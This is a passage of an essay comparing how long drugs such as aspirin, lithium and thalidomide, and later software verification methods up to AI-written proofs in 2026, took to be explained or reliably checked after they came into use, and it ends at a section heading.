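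Researchers have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that it is still unclear which matter most. *Windows to Consciousness* quotes a figure of more than 300 million patients given a general anaesthetic each year.

Penicillin took much less time to explain. Factories were producing it in bulk by about 1944, and in 1965 two research groups identified the step it blocks. A bacterium strengthens its wall by linking long chains together. Penicillin resembles the end of a chain, so it blocks the enzyme that makes the links, and the weakened wall bursts. Researchers could study this in a dish of bacteria without understanding the human body. Human cells have no such wall, which helps explain why penicillin harms so few patients.

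John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they do not know which of them accounts for the benefit. For about 20 years the leading theory was that lithium deprives overactive nerve cells of inositol, a substance they use to pass on signals. Another theory was that lithium blocks a different signalling chemical, cyclic AMP. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, by a researcher who tested both theories, argues that if the cyclic AMP theory were right, chemists should have been able to make a better drug by targeting cyclic AMP more precisely, and they have not. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, conclude that nobody has fully explained how lithium works. Doctors manage the risk of poisoning by measuring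 the amount of lithium in a patient's blood.

French psychiatrists began giving chlorpromazine to patients with psychosis in 1952. In 1963 Arvid Carlsson and Margit Lindqvist suggested that it blocks the receptors for dopamine or for related chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, but did not establish which. In 1975 and 1976 groups in Toronto and Baltimore found that the more tightly a drug of this type binds to dopamine receptors, the smaller the dose patients need. The same kind of evidence had misled researchers about ether, but the dopamine explanation has held up better, because for nearly 50 years every new drug for schizophrenia also acted on dopamine receptors.

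### How aspirin works

Aspirin is the best example of a drug whose action was eventually explained in full. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and for 72 years doctors knew that it reduced pain, fever and swelling but could not explain why one drug did all three.

Vane (1971), in *Inhibition of Prostaglandin Synthesis as a Mechanism of Action for Aspirin-Like Drugs*, found that the three effects all involve prostaglandins. The body makes prostaglandins from arachidonic acid, a fatty acid in cell membranes, and they help to cause fever and inflammation. *Aspirin* (Paez Espinosa, Murad and Khasawneh, 2011) describes Vane's experiment. He broke up cells from guinea pig lungs, added arachidonic acid and a measured amount of a drug, and kept the mixture at 37°C for half an hour. He then used the mixture's effect on a piece of rat colon to estimate how much prostaglandin had formed.

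The more aspirin Vane added, the less prostaglandin the mixture produced. Two related drugs also reduced it, one more strongly than aspirin and one less. Morphine, which also relieves pain, and hydrocortisone, which also reduces inflammation, had no effect. So the effect was specific to aspirin and its relatives. Two other papers in the same issue of the journal reported that aspirin also reduced prostaglandins from a dog's spleen and from human platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots.

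Later work explained the effect almost atom by atom. An enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, carries out the first step in making prostaglandins:

1. Arachidonic acid enters a long, narrow channel in the enzyme.
2. Near the end of the channel, one of the enzyme's building blocks, tyrosine 385, removes a hydrogen atom from the acid, which starts the reaction.
3. Aspirin attaches a small part of itself, an acetyl group, to serine 530, which lies across the channel from tyrosine 385.
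4. The acetyl group blocks the way, so the acid can no longer reach tyrosine 385 and the reaction cannot start.

The acetyl group stays on permanently. Most cells recover by making new COX, but platelets cannot, because they have no nucleus. Platelets use COX to make thromboxane, which causes them to clump together, so aspirin disables a platelet for the rest of its life. The body replaces its platelets in 8 to 11 days. If it replaces a tenth each day, only about 20 per cent will be working two days after the last dose. That is why 75 milligrams of aspirin a day, too little to have much effect elsewhere in the body, can help prevent heart attacks.

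The mechanism also explains why aspirin can cause stomach ulcers, its best-known side effect. Aspirin relieves headaches by reducing prostaglandins, but it reduces them throughout the body, including in the stomach, where they help protect the lining.

Even this explanation was incomplete. In 1991 researchers discovered a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, which cells make mainly during inflammation. Aspirin attaches its acetyl group to COX-2 too, but the channel is wider. *Unusual and atypical cyclooxygenase reactions* (Schneider and Brash, 2026) explains that the enzyme keeps working and makes a different product. Trials had also linked daily aspirin to cancer spreading less, without showing why. *Aspirin prevents metastasis by limiting platelet TXA2 suppression of T cell immunity* (Yang, Yamashita-Kanemaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a probable reason, found in mice. Thromboxane from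 platelets suppresses the immune cells that attack stray cancer cells, and aspirin removes that suppression.

*Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* lists at least five pathways that aspirin may affect and concludes that its mechanism is still unclear. By that standard, hardly any drug has been explained. A reasonable date for aspirin's explanation is 1971, when Vane answered the question doctors had been asking since 1899.

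### Receptors and the occupancy formula

Many drugs act on receptors, proteins to which the body's own signalling chemicals attach. Pharmacologists had a formula for how many receptors a drug occupies long before they could isolate a receptor. The physiologist A. V. Hill derived it in 1909.

Let p be the fraction of receptors with a drug molecule attached, and [D] the concentration of the drug. Molecules attach at a rate proportional to the concentration and to the fraction of free receptors, k₁[D](1 − p), and come off at a rate k₂p. When the two rates are equal, p stays constant:

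p = [D] / ([D] + K_d)

K_d is k₂ divided by k₁. It is also the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors, so a low K_d means the drug binds tightly. If K_d is 10 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre) and the drug's concentration is 30 nM, the drug occupies 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent, of the receptors.

*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) measured how tightly the painkiller nefopam binds to several candidate targets. One was a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from between nerve cells. Its K_d, the concentration at which nefopam occupies half of the protein, was about 29 nM. Patients' blood contains 48.5 to 183.1 nM of nefopam. By calculation, the drug would occupy 63 to 86 per cent of the protein at those concentrations, so the protein is a plausible target. The calculation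 cannot show that blocking it relieves pain.

Occupancy also doesn't determine the size or even the direction of an effect. One drug may switch on the receptors it occupies, while another occupies the same number and only blocks the body's own chemical from binding. The formula therefore lets a pharmacologist calculate how much of a known target a drug will occupy, but not predict what the patient will experience.

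### Why a known target does not predict side effects

Most drugs bind to more than one kind of molecule. Suppose the drug with a K_d of 10 nM also binds to a receptor in the heart, but less tightly, with a K_d of 300 nM.

| Concentration | Intended receptor occupied | Heart receptor occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 30 nM | 75% | 9% |
| 90 nM | 90% | 23% |
| 270 nM | 96% | 47% |

Raising the concentration from 90 to 270 nM increases occupancy by 6 percentage points at the intended receptor and 24 at the other. A doctor who raises the dose because a patient is not improving may therefore mostly increase the side effects.

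The pharmacologist can do this calculation only if he knows about the heart receptor. *Predicting new molecular targets for known drugs* (2009) compared 3,665 drugs with hundreds of possible targets and predicted thousands of unexpected links. The researchers confirmed, for example, that Prozac, an antidepressant, also blocks a receptor for adrenaline. Antipsychotics bind tightly to several types of receptor besides dopamine receptors, and *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) found no proof that these do or do not contribute to the benefit. Some accepted targets are wrong. Reference works listed two kinds of receptor as targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but it had almost no effect on either when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it.

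Drug companies test new compounds against lists of unwanted targets, but *The Missing Enzymes* (2025) reports that regulators have set no clear standard for what those lists should include, and that companies' choices vary widely.

A drug can also cause harm by doing what its designers intended. After the discovery of COX-2, chemists made painkillers that fit into a side pocket that COX-1, the original form, lacks. These drugs were meant to reduce inflammation without harming the stomach. Merck began selling one of them, rofecoxib, as Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

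The probable reason is that blood vessels use COX-2 to make a substance that stops platelets from clumping, while platelets use COX-1 to make the thromboxane that causes clumping. Blocking only COX-2 reduced the first substance but not the thromboxane. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an imbalance by 1999, but they could not calculate from the mechanism how many patients it would harm. An interpretability researcher who found the feature behind one behaviour of a model would face the same problem, because the feature might also contribute to behaviours that nobody had tested.

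### Thalidomide

Doctors discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects 49 years before anyone found out how. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced it as a sedative in 1957, and its use spread to more than 40 countries, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew it that November. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* puts the number of reported cases at more than 10,000.

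Doctors made the connection because the defect was obvious at birth and otherwise extremely rare. If a drug had instead raised the rate of a common heart defect from 8 to 10 in 1,000 births, a doctor who delivered 200 babies a year, all to mothers taking the drug, would have seen an average of 2 cases a year instead of 1.6 and would not have noticed the increase.

Animal tests might not have revealed the danger either, because the usual laboratory animals are rats and mice. *Cereblon-Based Small-Molecule Compounds to Control Neural Stem Cell Proliferation in Regenerative Medicine* notes that thalidomide damages the limbs of unborn humans and rabbits but not those of rodents.

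Few American women took the drug, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The scandal led Congress to change the law in October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove not only that a new drug was safe but also, with well-controlled studies, that it worked. They did not have to explain how it worked, and *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* confirms that the FDA still does not require this.

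Researchers proposed that thalidomide damaged embryos through harmful forms of oxygen or by stopping blood vessels from growing into the limbs. *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* points out that neither theory identified the molecule the drug acts on. In 2010 Hiroshi Handa's group in Japan used thalidomide fixed to tiny beads to pull that molecule, cereblon, out of cells. Cereblon is part of the machinery that marks other proteins for destruction. When the group gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that could not bind thalidomide, the drug did much less damage to them.

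In 2015 *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* still described the steps between thalidomide binding to the protein cereblon and the limb damage as unclear. In 2018 two groups found that thalidomide causes cereblon to destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar limb defects.

By then thalidomide had been back in use for 20 years. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, both before anyone knew its target. American doctors could prescribe it only under strict rules on contraception and pregnancy testing. Such rules require knowing who is at risk and when, but not why the drug causes harm. They also work only if they are enforced, and in some developing countries where doctors use thalidomide for leprosy, babies are still born with defects caused by the drug.

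### Trials in place of explanations

The 1962 law relied on the controlled trial, whose modern form was then only 14 years old. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide which patients would receive it. This prevented doctors from giving the drug to the patients they thought most likely to recover, so the two groups differed only by chance at the start.

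Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. If the drug had made no difference, the probability of four or fewer of the 18 deaths falling in the treated group would have been about 0.6 per cent. To make this comparison, the researchers did not need to know how streptomycin killed the bacteria.

A trial can therefore do some of what a diagnostic science does. Its designers can calculate its chance of detecting a given harm, much as inspectors measure the probability of detecting a crack. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug that causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000. The chance that the trial produces no cases, and so misses the harm, is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to 74 per cent.

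Trials also miss harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, and harms to people who did not take part. A large trial of thalidomide that excluded pregnant women would have shown that it was an effective sedative but not that it caused birth defects. Streptomycin became less effective over time, because the bacteria in many patients became resistant to it within months.

A trial also cannot settle a question it was not designed to answer. The first large trial of digitalis with deaths as the main outcome took place in the 1990s, two centuries after Withering wrote about the drug. According to Askari, the initial analysis found no effect on deaths, but later analyses of the same data suggested that low doses prevent some deaths. The usual way to resolve such a disagreement is another trial.

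Doctors need trials even for a drug they understand as well as aspirin. In 2009 an American expert panel judged that aspirin could prevent first heart attacks in some healthy people, but, as Paez Espinosa and colleagues describe, others doubted that the benefit outweighed the bleeding. Both effects can be predicted from how aspirin works, but their size has to be measured. A trial in about 19,000 mostly healthy older people, published in 2018, found that aspirin did not significantly reduce heart disease and strokes. Serious bleeding occurred in 3.8 per cent of those on aspirin, compared with 2.8 per cent of those on a placebo.

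### Drugs that began with a mechanism

Sometimes the explanation came before the drug, as it did with statins. By the 1960s, biochemists had worked out how the body makes cholesterol and which enzyme controls the rate. In 1971, Akira Endo, at the Japanese company Sankyo, began testing thousands of fungi for a substance that would block that enzyme. He and his colleagues reported the first such substance in 1976, and a statin first went on sale in 1987.

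Imatinib also began with a known mechanism. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces, which creates an abnormal enzyme that constantly signals blood cells to multiply. Chemists designed a molecule to block such enzymes, and in 1996 Brian Druker and colleagues reported that it killed the leukaemia cells. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses, and the FDA approved the drug in 2001. But Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note that imatinib turned out to have several targets, which explain some of its benefits as well as its side effects.

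Such cases are less common than the state of molecular biology might suggest. A review cited in *A Knowledge‐Guided Graph Learning Approach Bridging Phenotype‐ and Target‐Based Drug Discovery* found that researchers had discovered only 123 of 1,144 approved small-molecule drugs purely by testing compounds against a chosen target. They discovered the rest at least partly by observing effects on cells, animals or patients. Target-based discovery has little to start from in psychiatry because, according to *Psychotropic Taxonomies*, no common disorder is well enough understood.

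The target of a drug discovered without a known mechanism can be identified later. Older reviews estimated that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target and up to 18 per cent had no well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues checked the cases one by one and found that the literature already contained a plausible target for most of them, leaving only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1 per cent, without one.

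The most recent count gives a higher figure, partly because a drug needs a known mechanism, not just a known target, to count as explained. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) classified the new drugs that American and European regulators approved from 2013 to 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8 per cent) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency's 424 (3 per cent). Of those 49, 32 were among the 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved, and the share among the FDA's other 398 drugs was about 4 per cent. So most new drugs now come with at least an outline of how they work, which digitalis, ether and aspirin lacked when they were introduced.

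### Dates for drugs

The first seven drugs in the table are famous partly because they were mysterious for so long, so their lags are probably longer than average. The table includes statins and imatinib to offset this, but two drugs are not enough to make it a fair sample. In cases marked "censored", researchers have not yet reached the milestone, so only a minimum lag is known. Counting lithium's lag from its FDA approval in 1970 instead of from Cade's report would reduce the minimum to 56 years.

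Pharmacologists do not yet have a predictive theory for any of these drugs, since they still need trials to learn how much good or harm a drug will do. The randomised trial, which dates from 1948, is the nearest equivalent of reliable inspection, though it detects common harms far better than rare ones. American law began requiring such evidence for new drugs in 1962, 177 years after Withering's book and 5 years after thalidomide was first sold.

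| Drug | Deployment | First explanation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalis | 1785 | 1957 (Skou's sodium pump) | 172 years |
| Ether | 1846 | Not by 2026 | At least 180 years (censored) |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 (Vane) | 72 years |
| Penicillin | About 1944 | 1965 (cell-wall enzyme) | About 21 years |
| Lithium | 1949 | Not by 2026 | At least 77 years (censored) |
| Chlorpromazine | 1952 | 1975 (dopamine receptor) | 23 years |
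| Thalidomide | 1957 | 2010 (cereblon) | 53 years |
| Statins | 1987 | 1976 (Endo) | 11 years before deployment |
| Imatinib | 2001 | 1996 (Druker) | 5 years before deployment |

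## Software verification from 1949 to 2026

Software differs from drugs because people write every instruction in a program, so in principle they can explain everything it does. Alan Turing showed how to prove a program correct in 1949, two years before computers came into routine use outside laboratories. But it took another 60 years for a team to prove that the core of a general-purpose operating system met its specification, and most programs still have no such proof.

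The lags in software are measured from 1951, when the US Census Bureau took delivery of a UNIVAC computer and the British catering firm J. Lyons began running a weekly job on its own machine, LEO.

### Proof compared with testing

A tester runs a program on some inputs and checks the outputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input. The specification is a precise statement of what the program should do, such as "the output is the larger of the two inputs".

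Even a tiny program can have too many inputs to test them all. If it takes two 32-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying every pair would take about 585 years.

Testers find many faults, but they cannot tell when they have found the last one. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes the difference between testing and proof as "how do you know when you're done" in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that tests have an advantage too, because anyone can read a bug report and see that the program failed. A proof covers every input, so a single mistake in its assumptions can make it worthless, and such mistakes are hard to see.

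### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

Turing presented his method on 24 June 1949, at a Cambridge conference to inaugurate the EDSAC computer. His three-page paper, *Checking a large routine*, uses the example of a program that calculates n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, by addition alone.

Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, restates the argument in modern form. The program has a counter r, which starts at 0, and a result u, which starts at 1. In each round it multiplies u by r + 1, through repeated addition, and then adds 1 to r. The proof has three steps:

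1. Before the first round, u = r!, because 0! is 1.
2. If u = r! before a round, then u becomes r! × (r + 1), which is (r + 1)!. The counter also goes up by 1, so u = r! again.
3. The program stops when r = n, and at that point u = n!. It must stop, because n − r falls by 1 in each round and cannot go below 0.

A statement that stays true from round to round, such as u = r!, is called an invariant. A tester could check that the program gives 120 for n = 5, but the invariant holds for every n.

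Turing's paper had little influence. The printed version contained several transcription errors, and a corrected one did not appear until 1984. Wiedijk says in *A large routine* that Turing already had the main concepts behind today's best approach, and that this is still not widely known. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a general method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. He attached a statement to each arrow of a flowchart and proved that each one followed from those before it. In 1969 Tony Hoare turned this method into a logic for the text of a program.

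Hoare's basic formula, now called a Hoare triple, is:

{P} C {Q}

It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The simplest command is an assignment, x := e, which gives the variable x the value of the expression e. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards from Q, replacing every x in Q with e to get the condition that must be true beforehand.

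Take the one-line program x := x + 1, and suppose its author wants x to be at least 1 afterwards. Q is then x ≥ 1. Replacing x with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is the same as x ≥ 0. This proves:

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

The proof covers every starting value from 0 upwards, but it assumes that x is a whole number with no upper limit. Many programs store numbers in 32 bits, and on most machines adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 then gives −2,147,483,648. For such a machine, P must also require that x is less than 2,147,483,647.

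Mistakes of this kind have gone unnoticed in programs that were proved correct. In 2006 the Google engineer Joshua Bloch reported that Java's standard program for searching a sorted list had contained one for about nine years. A well-known textbook had the same fault in a version that its author had proved correct. The proof didn't account for the limit on the size of the numbers that computers store.

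Hoare's logic came 18 years after deployment. It meets the definition of a predictive theory because a programmer can use it to work out what a program will do before running it.

### Why programmers did not use the theory

One obstacle was that, as Turing had proved in 1936, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to the program's own text, then ran forever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. An automatic checker must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or fail to finish on some programs. People could still prove particular programs correct, but they had to find the invariants themselves.

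Writing specifications was another obstacle. Even the specification for a sorting program can easily miss a requirement. If it says only that the output should be in ascending order, a program that always outputs an empty list meets it. The author has to add that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Larger programs are much harder to specify. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine should do, but they have no formula for a good seat.

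In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that verification would fail for a different reason. Mathematicians often publish false proofs. They come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. Real programs also change constantly, and each change could require a new proof.

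The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had called an earlier version of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, whatever people think of it. The more practical answer was the proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small piece of code does the checking and rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to read the proof itself. But the checker does not establish that the specification is the right one, and on that point De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were closer to the truth than their critics allowed.

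In 1978, De Millo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward had described an alternative that became known as mutation testing. The tester makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counts how many of the faults the tests detect. Tests that expose 45 of 50 planted faults have a detection rate of 90 per cent. As with the cracked aircraft parts given to inspectors, the rate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a programmer's worst mistake may be overlooking a case entirely.

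### Accidents, faulty chips and better tools

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found more than one fault in the program. One involved a counter that could hold only the values 0 to 255, so it returned to 0 every 256 steps, and at 0 the program skipped a check on the position of a part that belonged in the beam. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the part out of place.

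A test that pressed the button at random moments would have hit the fault about once in 256 tries, so 100 such tests would have had a 68 per cent chance of missing it. The manufacturer had also removed hardware safety devices that earlier models had used. The accidents made regulators pay more attention to medical software, mainly to how companies designed, tested and documented it, but regulators did not require proofs.

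An error in a computer chip did more to advance verification. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table that was missing five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected one random division in 9 billion, so a billion random tests would have had an 89 per cent chance of missing it. The company set aside $475 million for replacements.

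Chip makers then began to prove that their arithmetic circuits were correct. These circuits were a good place to start because nobody can patch a circuit after selling it, and division has a short, exact specification that everyone accepts.

Engineers also had a more automatic method, model checking, which two groups had invented independently in 1981 and 1982. A model checker examines every state a system can reach. Two traffic lights with three colours each have 9 combined states. The checker can show either that both lights are never green together or the sequence of steps that turns them both green. Twenty such lights have about 3.5 billion states. Around 1990 researchers found ways to handle large groups of states at once, which made the method practical for many circuits.

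Barrett helped create cvc5, a related tool that solves logical problems automatically. Most people who rely on it never write a proof. He told Latent Space that Amazon's systems call it billions of times a day.

### CompCert and seL4

Proofs about a program's source text usually depend on the compiler, which translates the text into machine instructions. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program already proved correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates CompCert to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in large-scale software verification. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

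In 2009 a team in Sydney finished verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use the processor and memory, so one fault in it can endanger everything else on the machine. The team specified how seL4 should behave and proved that its C code follows the specification for every input. The proof rules out crashes and any other departure from the specification.

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the first proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine are correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by the same team, describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code matches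 the C, which meant they no longer had to trust the compiler.

The verification took 20 person-years, a figure repeated in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That is 435 lines of C per person-year. The rate falls to 300 if we count only the lines the first proof covered and include the work of designing and writing the kernel, which brings the total to about 25 person-years. At 435 lines per person-year, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years, even if the difficulty grew no faster than the length. Some of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools, and the team expected a second proof of this kind to take about 6.

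### Bugs in verified programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested whether such laborious proofs keep bugs out. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The method found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested.

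CompCert had a few bugs too, but they were in parts the proof didn't cover or in its description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. After its developers fixed them, the Utah group spent about six years of processor time looking for cases in which CompCert produced wrong code. They found none, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. Testing with random programs cannot rule out remaining bugs, but the search was independent of the proof, and its result is some of the best evidence that verification works.

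Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked at three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Some could crash a server or return wrong results. None of them was in the part that the developers had proved correct:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk or other software | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
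| The verification tools | 2 |

A verified program still needs testing, especially where it connects to systems the proof doesn't cover. For example, a proof may assume that the network delivers whole messages of any length. If the code connecting the program to the network cuts off long messages, the verified part will run as proved, but on incomplete data.

### Proofs written by AI

By 2025 AI models had begun to take over writing proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an expert at the verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but still needed him as a kind of project manager. Language models are well suited to this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification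 much cheaper and bring it into the mainstream.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random or altered inputs and record any crash. Claude converted existing tests into specifications and proved that each specification held for every input.

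EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 test programs, any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors, so they do not depend on a compiler. The work took a few weeks.

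Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical test program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to fix the code first, the proof covers the repaired version, not the one people had already installed.

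The guarantee is much narrower than the one for seL4:

- It covers the parts of a library that the test programs use, not the whole library.
- It assumes a single thread, so it excludes faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once, as one of the Therac-25's did.
- It relies on a model of the processor and of Linux, and hardware may behave differently.
- It rules out crashes and similar failures, but not wrong answers.

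Claude also proved some stronger results. According to OpenNET, it showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matched a formal specification of Python's behaviour. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results were the same for 99.95 per cent of the programs, and the rest were known exceptions. Even with this proof, people needed tests to check that the specification described the real Python.

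The remaining human work was mostly outside the proof itself. People had written the fuzz tests over many years. The team also had to decide what to prove and make sure the models of the processor and Linux were accurate. Anthropic's report has 15 authors. If all 15 had worked full time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, not counting earlier work on the tools. The seL4 team spent 20 person-years on a single program, though it proved far more about that program.

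Others reported similar work within weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but far more common. The team used AI models guided by human experts. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. These proofs covered a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

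### Whether cheap proofs end the lag

To verify a program, somebody has to write the specification, model the machine it runs on, find the proof and check it. Proof assistants made checking easy decades ago. AI has now done the same for finding the proof, the step that took the most work for seL4. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the difficulty has moved to writing the specification and modeling the machine.

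Verification can fail when a claim is translated into a formal statement. In one example, a student reasons that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ, or 45. An AI system asked to state the student's claim formally added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would accept the proof.

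Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the computer accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5 per cent meant what they were supposed to. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular piece of server software worked. Claude essentially reproduced the description in a well-known research paper, which had little to do with the actual code. AI systems may get better at this, but somebody still has to decide what a program is for.

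Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this difficulty by specifying only that the program must not crash, which suits almost all software. But many serious faults cause no crash. A banking program that takes a payment from the wrong account and then exits normally meets this specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's unwritten rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The same problem would arise with an AI model, because nobody has written a specification of honesty that a proof could use.

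The objection from 1979 now also applies to specifications, which people still need to read even though nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof. Keles points out that CompCert and seL4 both had bugs even after outside experts had reviewed them at length and built other systems on them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. There are far too few experts to check whether each specification means anything.

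AI has shortened the wait for one kind of guarantee. A maintainer who wants a proof that an ordinary library will not crash can now realistically get one, 75 years after software was first deployed. AI has not ended the wait for software in general, because that would require specifications that nobody has written. No general law requires software makers to supply proofs, either. Aircraft makers, for example, must test their software, and a 2011 standard allows but does not require them to replace some of the tests with proofs.

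### Dates for software

Lags are counted from 1951. The table gives several dates for reliable inspection because each method covers a different range of faults.

| Milestone | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation of how to prove a program correct | 1949 (Turing) | 2 years before deployment |
| Predictive theory | 1969 (Hoare) | 18 years |
| Reliable inspection, planted faults | 1978 (mutation testing) | 27 years |
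| Reliable inspection, a proof that outsiders had tested | 2011 (CompCert) | 60 years |
| Reliable inspection, crashes in ordinary libraries | 2026 (Anthropic and Theorem) | 75 years |
| Reliable inspection, serious faults of all kinds | Not by 2026 | At least 75 years (censored) |
| Required practice, proofs for software in general | Not by 2026 | At least 75 years (censored) |

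## From single cases to a base rate

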